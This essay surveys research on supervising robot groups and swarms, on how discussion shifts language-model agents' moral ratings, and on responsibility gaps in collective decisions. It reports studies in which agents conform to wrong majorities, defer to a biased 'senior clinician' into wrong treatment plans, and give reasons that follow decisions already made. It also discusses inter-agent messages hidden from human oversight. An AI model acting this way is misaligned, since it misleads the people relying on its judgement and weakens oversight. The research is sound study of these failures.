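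If robots communicated in ordinary sentences so that people could follow them, their messages might also contain more private information. *The Interlocutor Effect* reports that messages to agents leaked less in JSON than in plain text. The average exaggerates the difference, because Llama 3.3 improved by 31 percentage points and the other three models by only 4 to 6.

As a compromise, robots could keep exchanging structured messages while a separate program translates them for people. The structure would limit what the robots could send, and people could read summaries such as "The cleaning robot sent the robot arm a map of the kitchen." The program would have to cover everything the robots transmit, or some of their communication would remain hidden from people.

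Rousi and colleagues also propose "pit-stops", where the machines halt so that users and experts can examine what the machines have learned. Pausing would give people time to read the messages that they don't have while the machines are talking. Pit-stops would be most useful if people could compare the messages with the data the machines actually sent and what they then did.

### How many robots one person can supervise

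Even if people can follow every message, they can't attend to every robot at once. Researchers in human-robot interaction use a simple estimate, called *fan-out*, of how many robots one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it ready to work alone again. If each robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, the fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can manage, is 50/10 + 1 = 6. While the first robot works alone, the operator has time to help five others for 10 seconds each before the first needs help again.

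Six such robots is the most one operator could handle, because they would take up all 60 seconds of every minute and leave no time for a break or an unexpected problem. The estimate also assumes that the robots need help one after another, that switching between them takes no time, and that helping one doesn't affect the rest.

These assumptions often fail when robots depend on each other. If one robot blocks a corridor, all six may stop together. The operator can help the first at once, but the sixth waits 50 seconds. The San Francisco power cut had a similar effect on a larger scale, when many robotaxis requested confirmation at the same time.

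Interaction times can grow as well. Suppose that whenever the operator redirects one robot, a neighbour also needs a new route, so each intervention takes 20 seconds instead of 10. The fan-out falls to 50/20 + 1 = 3.5, so one operator can handle only three robots. If the blocked corridor also shortens the neglect time to 20 seconds, the fan-out falls to 2. A company that tested its robots one at a time and gave each operator six would have too few operators when the robots got in each other's way.

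### Controlling a swarm

An operator can't attend to hundreds of robots individually, but can give a command to the whole swarm, such as to spread out, move north or come back. Giving the command takes about as long for 500 robots as for 50, so fan-out is no longer the limit. However, the operator loses some precision and may not be able to predict where any particular robot will go.

Researchers have found that a swarm sometimes performs better if its human operator waits before giving the next command, an effect they call *neglect benevolence*. In the fan-out model, by contrast, a robot's performance only gets worse the longer it goes without attention.

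In a hypothetical case, 100 floating robots search a lake for pollution. Each moves away from its nearest neighbours until they are evenly spaced. After ten minutes, most are still in the north, and a worried operator orders the swarm south. The robots already heading there overshoot, and a new gap opens in the north. If the operator had waited five more minutes, the robots would have covered the lake without help.

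Waiting would be wrong if the robots were drifting towards swimmers, so the operator needs to be able to tell whether a swarm is still settling or going wrong. A display of current positions may not be enough for this. It would help to see where the robots are likely to be in five minutes, with and without a new command.

The warning also has to come early enough for the operator to prevent harm. If an operator takes one minute to notice a problem and another to decide what to do, and the swarm takes three minutes to respond, the warning must come at least five minutes before the harm. Robots that drift at half a metre per second travel 150 metres in that time. If the alarm sounded when they were 50 metres from the swimmers, the operator would be formally in control but unable to prevent a collision, and might be blamed for it.

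Winfield and colleagues consider human monitoring and, if necessary, intervention essential for real-world swarms. They want engineers to design the human-swarm interface alongside the robots and test it in trials with real robots. If only a small cluster misbehaves, operators might remove it while the rest keep working. After an accident that causes harm, they may have to withdraw the whole swarm. A stop button isn't enough for this, because somebody has to collect the robots, and a flying robot can't simply switch off in mid-air.

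They also propose a governance board that could order changes to how the swarm operates. It would include representatives of affected groups, the leader of the operating team and at least one independent expert. The board would watch closely during a probationary period, reduce its supervision once unexpected behaviour became rare enough, and return to close supervision after a serious accident. The board makes up for some of the limits of a single operator because it can notice patterns over several weeks that nobody could catch in a few seconds.

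To do this, the board needs logs of what each robot sensed and did, where the swarm was, and when operators intervened. These logs also pool data from many robots, so a courier swarm's logs could show who receives parcels from a pharmacy and who hasn't answered the door all week. The advice to delete images quickly therefore conflicts with the need for evidence after an accident. One solution would be to keep positions and commands for longer, restrict who can read them, and delete images within hours unless someone reports an incident.

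## How discussion changes the moral judgements of AI agents

Language-model agents can change one another's moral judgements through discussion. A developer who tests how one model answers moral questions may therefore not learn what a group of agents would decide.

A model in a group bases its answer on what the other agents wrote as well as on the question. Even copies of one model can disagree, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the copies voted without discussion, their average answer would match the average of one model asked many times. Reading each other's answers can shift that average. In a group of different models, the agents also start with different views because of their training.

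### Six models, alone and in groups

Utilitarians judge an act by its total benefit to everyone it affects. Experiments on moral dilemmas usually test one consequence of this view, which is accepting harm to some people for a greater total benefit. Supporters of duty-based ethics instead judge an act by whether it follows moral rules. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) illustrates the difference with lying, which is wrong in itself on a duty-based view but justified on a utilitarian one if the truth would cause harm.

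*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) compared the moral judgements of lone agents with those of groups. The study used GPT-4.1 and five open models, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. A lone agent read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of a model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and gave a new rating in each. They were told to seek a consensus and to change their opinion if the arguments warranted it. Each agent then wrote a reflection with a final rating, and was told to assume that the others would not see it.

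In personal dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five, groups rated the harmful act as more acceptable than lone agents did. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person and saves several.

The researchers estimated the size of the shift as β, where discussion multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by e^β. For personal dilemmas, β was 0.594, so the odds rose by a factor of about 1.8. If a lone agent had a 20% chance of rating an act 5 or higher, an agent in a group would have about a 31% chance. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

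The shift was smallest for GPT-4.1 (0.57), where it was significant only in groups of three. It was largest for Gemma 3 (1.65), where it would raise the same 20% chance to about 57%. Lone agents' average ratings on personal dilemmas were below the neutral point of 4, ranging from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ.

Lone agents answered once, while groups had six rounds to reconsider, so some of the shift might also have appeared if lone agents had been given six attempts. The instruction to seek a consensus may also have contributed to the shift.

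Groups of people show a similar shift. Rokosz and colleagues, cited by Keshmirian and colleagues, found that people in groups become more sensitive to consequences but care as much about moral rules as before. The language models did not all shift in the same way. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when this led to the best outcome. Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which no utilitarian would recommend.

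Another questionnaire measured two parts of utilitarianism separately. *Instrumental harm* is the willingness to harm some people for a greater good, and *impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone, even at a cost to oneself. In groups, five of the six models agreed more with statements in favour of instrumental harm. The paper also reports an overall rise in impartial beneficence, but its estimates for individual models show a fall in five of the six, and three of those falls are statistically significant. Most groups therefore seem to have become more willing to accept sacrifices by others but not to endorse making their own, which would make the change only partly utilitarian.

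### One dilemma from first rating to last

In one dilemma, a parent lives in occupied territory with two children. An enemy doctor who performs fatal experiments demands that the parent bring him one of the children within 24 hours. If the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The utilitarian argument is that giving up one child saves the other, while the duty-based objection is that a parent must never hand over a child to be killed.

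The paper prints a discussion of this dilemma between two agents, with these ratings of the decision to choose:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Private reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Agent 1 wrote first, so its rating of 2 is the closest to an answer given without discussion. It noted that one child might survive, but that the parent would be complicit in the doctor's crime. Agent 2 stressed that the parent was acting under threat and gave a 3. Agent 1 accepted this point and moved to 4. Agent 2 then described the choice as "moral resilience", a desperate attempt to preserve parental love, and moved to 5.

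After that, the agents mostly repeated themselves. In round 4, Agent 2 added that people can grow after trauma and suggested that the ratings might still be too low. It raised its rating to 6, and Agent 1 did the same in the next round. In private, Agent 1 then raised its rating again, to 7.

The change in the early rounds looks like persuasion, since the threat to the parent is clearly relevant. But a threat mainly makes the parent's act forgivable, which is different from making it right. The scale did not distinguish the two, so part of the rise may be sympathy for the parent. The argument behind the last step is weak, because a survivor's personal growth hardly makes it more acceptable to hand over a sibling.

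Other results suggest that groups became more lenient. An automated classifier found approval in 12% of the lone agents' arguments and 33% of the groups' arguments. However, leniency can't explain all the results, because several models agreed less with statements about impartial beneficence.

The private rating is less informative than a person's would be. A person who returned to a 2 in private would probably have agreed with the group only to avoid conflict. Agent 1 did not return to a 2, but its private prompt contained the whole discussion, including its own earlier ratings. A better test would show the arguments, without any ratings, to a fresh copy of the model.

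### Larger groups and mixed groups

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, made a closer comparison in one respect by giving lone agents and group members the same basic prompt, which told all of them that they belonged to a group. Agents from six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated 90 moral statements alone and in groups of six. Each group contained either six copies of one model or one agent from each model.

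Most groups converged on one answer after four rounds. For most models, solo ratings did not reliably predict group ratings. Groups often moved further towards the end of the scale that the agents already favoured.

This is hard to reconcile with a general utilitarian shift. Lone models in this experiment tended to reject instrumental harm, so a group that exaggerated their view would reject it more firmly, whereas most of the groups Keshmirian and colleagues tested came to accept it more. The two teams used different models and instructions, and only one told agents to seek a consensus, which may explain the difference. A developer therefore can't adjust a lone model's score for the effect of discussion by adding a fixed amount.

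Erisken and colleagues also found that the wording of statements strongly affected models' scores. One statement said it was right to cause extreme pain in an experiment that would produce a painkiller for millions. They reversed it to say that letting the millions suffer was right, and reversed the rating scale to match, so an agent with a stable view should get the same score both times. Yet most models' scores for instrumental harm changed considerably, sometimes from one side of neutral to the other. A shift after discussion is weak evidence that discussion changed an agent's view if rewording the question produces a shift just as large.

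To find out why agents changed their answers, the researchers had another model classify the reasons the agents gave. Claude cited peer pressure in about 63% of the relevant responses, Llama in 43% and Gemini in 0.2%, so replacing one model with another could change how easily a group agrees.

In another version, a supervisor spoke to each agent separately and passed on summaries of what the others had said. When the supervisor was also told to talk agents out of their first answers, the share of responses citing peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. Flattery of the supervisor stayed at 0.3%. The researchers conclude that the agents were relying more on each other. However, the agents knew of each other's views only through the supervisor, so its influence could easily have looked like peer pressure.

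### Majorities and experts

Huang and colleagues tested the influence of majorities and experts in the set of simulations that included their price-fixing sellers. Unlike most moral dilemmas, the tasks in these tests have right answers, so it is easier to see when a group has followed the wrong agent.

In one task, ten agents assessed a false news story. Seven relied on popular sources that repeated it, and three checked specialist sources that corrected it. Another agent summarised the evidence and wrongly judged the story true in 6 of 10 runs. The task had no balanced group for comparison, so the majority may not have caused all six errors.

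A second task, in which ten agents advised a moderator on an overheating phone, gives better evidence. The analyst agents had read customer reviews and wanted to slow down the processor. The engineer agents had found a software bug and wanted to fix it, which was the right answer. The researchers varied which side had a majority of seven and which solution the moderator favoured at first.

| Majority | Moderator's initial view | Moderator's outputs that agreed with the majority |
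|---|---|---|
| Engineers (right) | Agreed with majority | 97.5% |
| Engineers (right) | Opposed majority | 72.5% |
| Analysts (wrong) | Agreed with majority | 66.6% |
| Analysts (wrong) | Opposed majority | 50% |

A moderator that initially opposed the majority often adopted the majority's view by the end of the discussion. It switched in three of four runs when the majority was right. When the majority was wrong, it switched in all four runs, abandoning the right answer over five rounds of discussion.

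The table also suggests that evidence influenced the moderator's judgement. Whatever its initial view, the moderator agreed more often with a majority that was right than with one that was wrong. This conclusion is tentative because there were only four runs per condition. Seven agents also send more arguments than three, so even a moderator that ignored the number of votes could have favoured the larger side.

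The test of authority had a much clearer result. Five agents handled a clinical case in turn. The second used medical guidelines to recommend the correct treatment. The third played a senior clinician with strong biases and recommended a wrong one. The fourth checked for problems such as allergies and dosing errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

The final plan was correct in all ten runs that didn't mention the clinician's status. It was wrong in all ten runs where the prompts for the last two agents described the clinician as highly experienced, even though those prompts also warned that authorities can be mistaken. Both sets of runs included the clinician's bad recommendation, so the description of the clinician made the difference. Ten runs can't establish that the failure always happens, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance.

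### New arguments, conformity or rank

An agent may change its moral judgement because it reads a good argument, conforms to the others, or defers to an agent of higher rank. The final answer can be the same in all three cases, but the reasons to trust it are very different.

Rank is an unlikely explanation for the utilitarian shift, since the agents were copies with equal roles. Simple conformity doesn't explain it well either. Suppose each of three copies has a 30% chance of approving a harmful act, and a lone dissenter always joins the other two. The group then approves only if at least two agents start out in favour:

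3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The chance of approval falls from 30% to about 22%. Following the majority strengthens whatever view is already common, which fits the exaggerated ratings that Erisken and colleagues found. But in the personal dilemmas, lone agents gave ratings below neutral on average and discussion raised the ratings, so something in the messages must have favoured higher ones. This could have been better arguments, or a habit of agreeing with the other agent and going one step further, as the two agents did with the parent's choice.

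Experiments could separate the causes of a changed judgement by varying what an agent reads. If the agent changes its answer after reading only the others' reasons, without names or votes, the arguments matter. If it changes its answer after seeing only that two of three agents approve, it is conforming. If the same message sways it more when attributed to a senior doctor than to a trainee, it is deferring to rank. A control group of agents should reconsider alone for the same number of rounds, to show how much of the change comes from extra thinking.

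Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran several such tests on three small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B. A third of their 2,400 questions concerned values and moral judgement, and the rest knowledge, reasoning and safety. Three copies of a model debated each question, while other copies reconsidered it alone for the same number of rounds.

For agents that had changed their answer, the researchers went back to the moment before the agent began to write its reasons and made it answer immediately. After a debate, Qwen3.5-9B already gave its eventual new answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it had reconsidered alone. The other two models showed the same pattern. An agent's written reasons may therefore come after its decision, which casts doubt on studies that classify those reasons to find out why the agent changed its answer.

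However, an agent that decides early isn't necessarily conforming. People can also find an argument convincing as soon as they read it and explain why afterwards. When the researchers separated the parts of a message, the reasoning had more influence than the bare answer, although the effects varied by model. This suggests that the arguments themselves influence agents, but reasoning usually reveals which answer its author prefers, so it may also carry some social pressure.

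A stated record of being right influenced all three models more than professional status did. This deference is sensible, because a good record is stronger evidence than a title. It also offers some hope for the clinical case, where the agents learned that the clinician was experienced but not how often the clinician had been right.

### Examining the models' internals

If agents' explanations are unreliable, researchers can look at the computations that produce their answers. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) proposes doing this for groups of agents with *mechanistic interpretability*, which traces a model's behaviour to specific parts of its internal workings. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

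One research proposal distinguishes *toxic agreement*, where agents copy and amplify one another's harmful content, from *groupthink*, where pressure to conform produces a consensus despite contrary evidence. Researchers would measure individual agents, the messages between them and the behaviour of the whole group. For each failure, they would then write a "mechanism card" that records which internal parts cause it, the evidence for this, and where to intervene.

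In one hypothetical example, two agents discuss whether to exclude a group of people from a forum and drift towards doing so. Researchers find that one part of the second agent's model copies harmful words from the first agent's last message. When they weaken that part's effect, the same discussion no longer ends in exclusion. They would then make the change permanent by retraining only the parts involved, and test whether it works in other situations.

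Examining the agents' internal workings could add information that tests of behaviour can't. Two agents might both move their rating from 3 to 5, one because it copied a number and the other because it processed an argument about the patient. Changing the internal part suspected of causing the move and rerunning the discussion would show whether it did.

In a simple experiment of this kind, Batra and colleagues blocked *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, from reaching the other agents' messages. This removed nearly all of the measured influence in two models but left about a fifth in Qwen3.5-9B, which can also carry information forward by another route. A card written for one model may therefore miss part of the cause in another. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and note that such analysis takes a lot of computing power for large groups.

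Even a complete explanation of why an agent changed its mind would not show whether it should have, because a model may use the same parts whether it copies a correct answer or a wrong one.

### When a shift is a moral problem

Discussion is supposed to change minds, so a difference between solo and group answers is not in itself an error. For example, the child the parent hands over would die either way, and choosing saves the other. Many people would think a rating of 6 more reasonable than a rating of 2, even if they disliked the agents' talk of personal growth. A lone agent's first answer may simply reflect training that makes it avoid anything that mentions harm.

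Keshmirian and colleagues accept that some causes of a shift are easier to defend than others, and give impartiality as an example, since courts depend on it. They also cite an experiment by Ueshima and colleagues in which groups of people divided limited resources less equally after a discussion, but in ways that benefited those with least.

On questions with known answers, Batra and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a vote among agents that had not talked. After debate, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when they reconsidered alone. In longer debates, three agents together provided little more than one independent opinion. A person who treats their agreement as three separate confirmations will be too confident, whether the question is factual or moral.

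Moral dilemmas rarely have a known correct answer, but researchers can still assess how a group of agents reached its view. A shift in the group's judgement deserves more trust if it persists when the dilemma is reworded, if it doesn't depend on which agent spoke first, and if the agents give a relevant reason that also persuades a new reader. It deserves less trust if the ratings keep rising after the agents have stopped making new arguments.

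The setting also matters. Suppose a hospital asks three agents whether to move a slowly recovering patient out of intensive care so that two other patients can use the bed in turn. A lone agent rates the move 3, and the hospital approves the system based on such answers. After discussion, the three agents together rate it 5. If the hospital acts on any rating above 4, the patient loses the bed because discussion raised the rating, an effect the hospital never tested for.

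A doctor has a duty to care for their own patient, even when two other people would benefit more. A panel of AI agents that advises the doctor should respect that duty. But if a panel plans how many beds a region needs, comparing total benefits is part of its job, and a drift towards protecting whoever already has a bed could be a more serious fault than a drift towards maximising total benefit. A hospital therefore has to decide which duties a panel must respect before it can tell whether discussion has made the panel's judgements worse.

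It is uncertain whether a real panel would drift this way, because moving a patient is less direct than pushing someone to their death, and discussion had no significant effect on judgements of impersonal dilemmas. That experiment also used older models than a hospital would probably use now. The failure with the senior clinician is closer to hospital work, although it involved a wrong treatment rather than a conflict of duties.

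The hospital can find out by testing the whole panel on cases like its own, with the same roles, instructions and number of rounds. It could record each agent's ratings before and after the discussion and show both to a doctor. Huang and colleagues also suggest requiring a minority report, which would preserve the case for the patient even if every agent later agreed to the move. For the duty of care, a fixed rule may be safer than any discussion. Under such a rule, the panel could recommend moving a patient only if the patient's own doctor had already judged it safe.

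## Who is responsible for what a group of machines does

If a patient's own doctor must approve any move out of intensive care, a specific person is accountable for a bad move. Without such a rule, a hospital that follows the advice of a panel of AI agents may find afterwards that no one in particular made the decision.

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* in two ways, according to Naumov and Tao (2025) in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. The first concerns who acts. If a robot is not a moral agent, it makes little sense to blame it for an accident, even when only one robot is involved. The second concerns how a group decides. The rules may leave no single participant able to prevent the outcome, which can also happen in a committee made up entirely of people.

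These problems need different remedies. Even if a law made every agent on the hospital's panel a legal person, none of them could still have stopped a move that the other two supported. If one agent decided everything, it would be clear which machine was the cause, but punishing it would still be pointless. By the one-machine test, only the problem with the group's rules is an interaction concern.

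Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 when writing about machines that learn. As Krook (2026) summarises his argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a manufacturer normally answers for defects in its products, but it can't foresee or control what a learning machine will do, so blaming the manufacturer seems unfair. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. Krook adds that users are in much the same position, since an agent may depart from their instructions through its own errors or a third party's manipulation.

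### Many hands and the nearest human

When many people at a company contribute to a bad outcome, it is often unclear which of them is responsible. Business ethicists call this the problem of *many hands*. Krook thinks groups of agents create the same problem. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect it to make accountability hard to track in large systems (*Distributional AGI Safety*, 2025). *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behaviour.

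Responsibility can be unclear even in a system with two parts. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to score each payment for risk and reviews those that score 0.75 or more. A payment scores 0.72, goes through, and turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it too low, or the threshold may have been wrong for that type of payment. Different teams may be in charge of the model and the threshold, and each can say that its part worked as intended.

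Solozobov lists six kinds of evidence that an investigator needs to reconstruct a decision. In Solozobov's assessment, which is based on an analysis of designs rather than a count of real investigations, a system of fixed rules supplies five of them automatically, while a system of agents that delegate to one another supplies none in full. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, similarly warns that even developers may be unable to follow how several agents negotiated a result, which makes it hard to apply the usual rules on medical liability.

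The problem of many hands can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Solozobov cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone*, which describes a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The remote operators who faced a backlog of stalled robotaxis in San Francisco could easily have been blamed in this way. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* lists holding the nearest operator liable as one way the law can reach a morally unsatisfactory result.

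To tell a responsible operator from a convenient one, it helps to ask what the operator could have done.

### Who could have prevented it

Naumov and Tao define an agent, human or artificial, as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the decision, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

Suppose that three AI agents vote secretly on a loan, and the majority decides. They approve it, and the borrower is soon unable to repay. No agent could have guaranteed a refusal by voting no, because the other two could still have approved the loan, so nobody is responsible. This holds even if the vote was 2–1. Either agent in favour would have changed the result by switching, but when they voted, neither could guarantee a refusal. Nobody is responsible for a wrongful refusal either, because no agent could have guaranteed an approval.

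In another version of this case, a human supervisor can decide alone or delegate the decision to the three agents. If the supervisor delegates and the agents approve the bad loan, the agents are still not responsible, but the supervisor is, because the supervisor could have refused the loan at the start. Naumov and Tao's own example is a dean who leaves an unpopular decision to a committee. By their definition, the dean is still responsible for the decision.

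They call somebody a *dictator* at a point in the decision if that person can guarantee either result from there. A decision is an *elected dictatorship* if every possible course of it passes through such a point, though the dictator need not be the same person each time. They prove that a yes-or-no decision has no responsibility gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. The proof assumes perfect information, meaning that everyone knows what happened in earlier steps, although votes within one step can be secret.

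A dictator, who can settle the matter alone, closes the gap because they could have guaranteed the opposite result. Conversely, if in some course of the loan decision nobody ever has that power, the decision has a gap. If nobody can guarantee either result at any point in that course, nobody could have prevented the outcome. Otherwise, there is a first point at which someone can guarantee a result. Suppose agent A can guarantee approval there but not refusal. A can then steer towards approval while the others avoid giving A the power to guarantee refusal, so the loan is approved. Nobody could have guaranteed refusal, because no one could guarantee either result before that point, A never gained the power to guarantee refusal, and no one else could have that power while A could guarantee approval.

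Information matters because people can have a power without knowing how to use it. Suppose the supervisor has two buttons, "confirm" and "reverse", but can't see what the agents recommended. One button approves the loan and the other refuses it, so the supervisor could bring about either result, but only by luck. Naumov and Tao give the similar example of drawing straws, where it seems wrong to blame somebody for picking the short one. When information is imperfect, they hold an agent responsible only if it also knew which strategy would work.

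The exact match between dictators and the absence of gaps then no longer holds. There are still no gaps if, in every course of the decision, someone knows how to bring about either result, but this is no longer necessary. Someone must still know how to bring about one result and have some way, perhaps unknowingly, to bring about the other. This weaker condition doesn't guarantee that there are no gaps. A third button marked "refuse" would give the supervisor this kind of power. The supervisor would then be responsible for bad approvals, but not for wrongful refusals, because they still wouldn't know which button approves the loan. Showing the supervisor the recommendation would be enough to close both gaps.

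The definition rests on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 in order to argue against it. A man might commit a crime willingly, without knowing that someone would have forced him to if he had hesitated. He could not have done otherwise, but most people would still blame him. An agent that votes for a bad loan that the others would have approved anyway is in a similar position. A responsibility gap in Naumov and Tao's sense therefore doesn't prove that everyone involved is blameless.

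### The cost of giving one person the power

The theorem seems to recommend giving one person the final say. Whether this is wise depends on why there was a group in the first place. Suppose each agent misjudges 10% of loans, independently of the others. A majority of three is then wrong

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the time. Out of 1,000 loans, the panel makes 28 mistakes for which nobody answers. A lone supervisor who is no more accurate than one agent makes 100, and answers for all of them. Most applicants would probably prefer the panel. Its advantage would be smaller if the agents ran the same model, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

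If 1,000 loan applications arrive in an eight-hour day, a supervisor who can delegate decisions has less than 29 seconds for each. Naumov and Tao's definition still makes the supervisor responsible for every loan, because it depends on what they had the power to do and not on how much time they had to do it. A bank that relied on this supervisor for both accuracy and responsibility would make them a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent.

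A less demanding solution works if only one of the two results is harmful. If the bank worries mainly about bad approvals, it can require all three agents to agree. Each agent can prevent an approval by voting no, so all three are responsible for a bad one, and no agent can approve alone. Naumov and Tao describe a similar rule for American nuclear missiles, where the president has to authorise a launch and two officers have to turn their keys at the same time. All three are responsible if the missiles are launched. If the country needed a launch and none happened, nobody is responsible, because no one could have guaranteed it.

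The bank's rule has the same weakness, because nobody answers for a wrongful refusal. The bank could add an appeals officer with the power to approve refused loans, who would then answer for refusals that applicants appeal. But the agents would lose their vetoes, since a loan they refused might still be approved on appeal, and the gap would move back to approvals. To close both gaps, the bank must give somebody the power to decide alone, as the theorem implies.

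Naumov and Tao note that their theorem fails when there are more than two possible results. Suppose the options are to approve a loan, refuse it or ask for more documents. One agent crosses out an option, and three others choose between the remaining two by secret vote. The first agent could have prevented whichever result occurs by crossing it out, so it is always responsible, but no single agent can guarantee a result. A group with three options can therefore spread power more widely and still have someone responsible. However, it seems harsh to hold the first agent responsible for a refusal when it could only rule out one of the three results, without knowing which of the other two the others would choose.

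### Deciding in turn

Another way to reduce gaps is to have agents act in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a dance competition. A team must send a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each have a red, a white and a blue costume, forget to coordinate, and arrive in three different colours. None of them could have guaranteed a match. If they had chosen in turn, with Ann last, she could have matched one of the men, so she alone would have been responsible for a mismatch.

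The order in which agents choose affects who is responsible. If Ann chooses first, either Bob or Charles can match her, and both are responsible if neither does. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion* of responsibility and also consider it a problem, because each man can blame the other or leave the matter to him. Traffic rules about who gives way also put decisions in order, as does a rule that the second delivery robot to reach a narrow pavement must wait. The robot rule also makes it clear who was at fault if the robots block each other.

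A gap in responsibility can remain even when agents decide one after another. In many American states, a prisoner facing execution can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses first, and the prisoner is executed and later found innocent. Neither could have guaranteed that he would live, because the governor couldn't overrule the board and might have refused even if the board had agreed.

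In the loan example, having the agents vote in turn closes the responsibility gap in some cases. Suppose they approve a bad loan. If the first two agents disagreed, the third had the deciding vote and is responsible for the approval. If the first two both approved, the third couldn't change the result, and neither of the first two could have guaranteed a refusal, so the gap remains.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) ask who is responsible for the gap itself in such cases. If either of the first two agents had voted no, the third would have had the deciding vote and would have been responsible if the loan still went through. The first two are *second-order responsible* because each could have made sure that somebody would answer for a bad approval.

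The same reasoning applies to a conference where nobody reviews a paper. If the organisers assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If they didn't, the chair is responsible for leaving the job unassigned. This may be the most practical idea in the literature on responsibility gaps. A company that sends robots into a hospital can't foresee everything they will do there, but it can appoint someone with the power to stop them, and if it doesn't, that failure is easy to identify.

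Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in turn, and an acceptable result was possible, then someone is always responsible at order *n* or lower. This closes every responsibility gap without a dictator, but the responsibility can be slight. With ten agents, the most we can say may be that someone is tenth-order responsible, which would carry little weight in court.

Responsibility in this sense can also be too slight for the party that caused the harm. In another example from Jiang and Naumov, three factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A acts first and dumps its 20 kg. It is only third-order responsible, because one of the other factories might have killed the fish anyway. The law and most people would blame factory A first. Jiang and Naumov also mention a different concept, responsibility for "seeing to it" that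 something happens, which would apply to A because its action guaranteed the harm.

The reverse error is also possible. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into the back of his car. He could have avoided the collision by driving on, while the lorry driver could not have stopped in time. By this definition, only the uncle was responsible, even though he had obeyed the law. The definition identifies who could have prevented the harm, but deciding whether they should have done so requires a separate standard.

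Jiang and Naumov also show that checking for gaps is computationally hard, even when each agent acts once in a fixed order. A designer can list all eight ways that three agents can vote, but 20 agents can vote in more than a million ways, and there is probably no shortcut that works for every set of rules. Companies with large teams of agents would do better to choose rules that are simple enough to check.

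### How much responsibility each agent bears

An insurer that has to divide a bill needs amounts. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure based on what the agents actually did:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make one agent's act decisive. An agent whose act was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch sides to make it 6–5, at which point one more switch would change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter in the majority is decisive and has a degree of 1, as Halpern's later *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) confirms.

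| Vote | Other changes needed (k) | Degree for each majority voter |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |

Under Chockler and Halpern's approach, each agent on the loan panel has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if the vote is 3–0, and each agent in favour has a degree of 1 if it is 2–1. Naumov and Tao would hold none of them responsible in either case. The results differ because Chockler and Halpern judge each agent with all the votes known, while Naumov and Tao consider what an agent could have guaranteed when it voted.

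The degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. Those of the six majority voters in a 6–5 vote add up to 6, and those of the eleven voters in a unanimous vote add up to less than 2. An insurer would have to rescale the degrees to use them as shares.

The measure can also reward bad behaviour. Suppose again that a stretcher can get past three delivery robots at a hospital entrance but not four. If four robots are waiting, each has a degree of 1. If seven are waiting, three others would have to leave before any one robot became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/4. Each robot seems less responsible even though the entrance is more crowded. If all seven belong to one company, it is sensible to treat the company as a single agent with a degree of 1, because its decision to send them was decisive.

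Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what an agent knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. This distinction would help an agent that passed on another company's false data in good faith, while still allowing blame for a company that should have checked the data. Chockler and Halpern caution that neither measure amounts to moral responsibility, because both leave out intentions and available alternatives.

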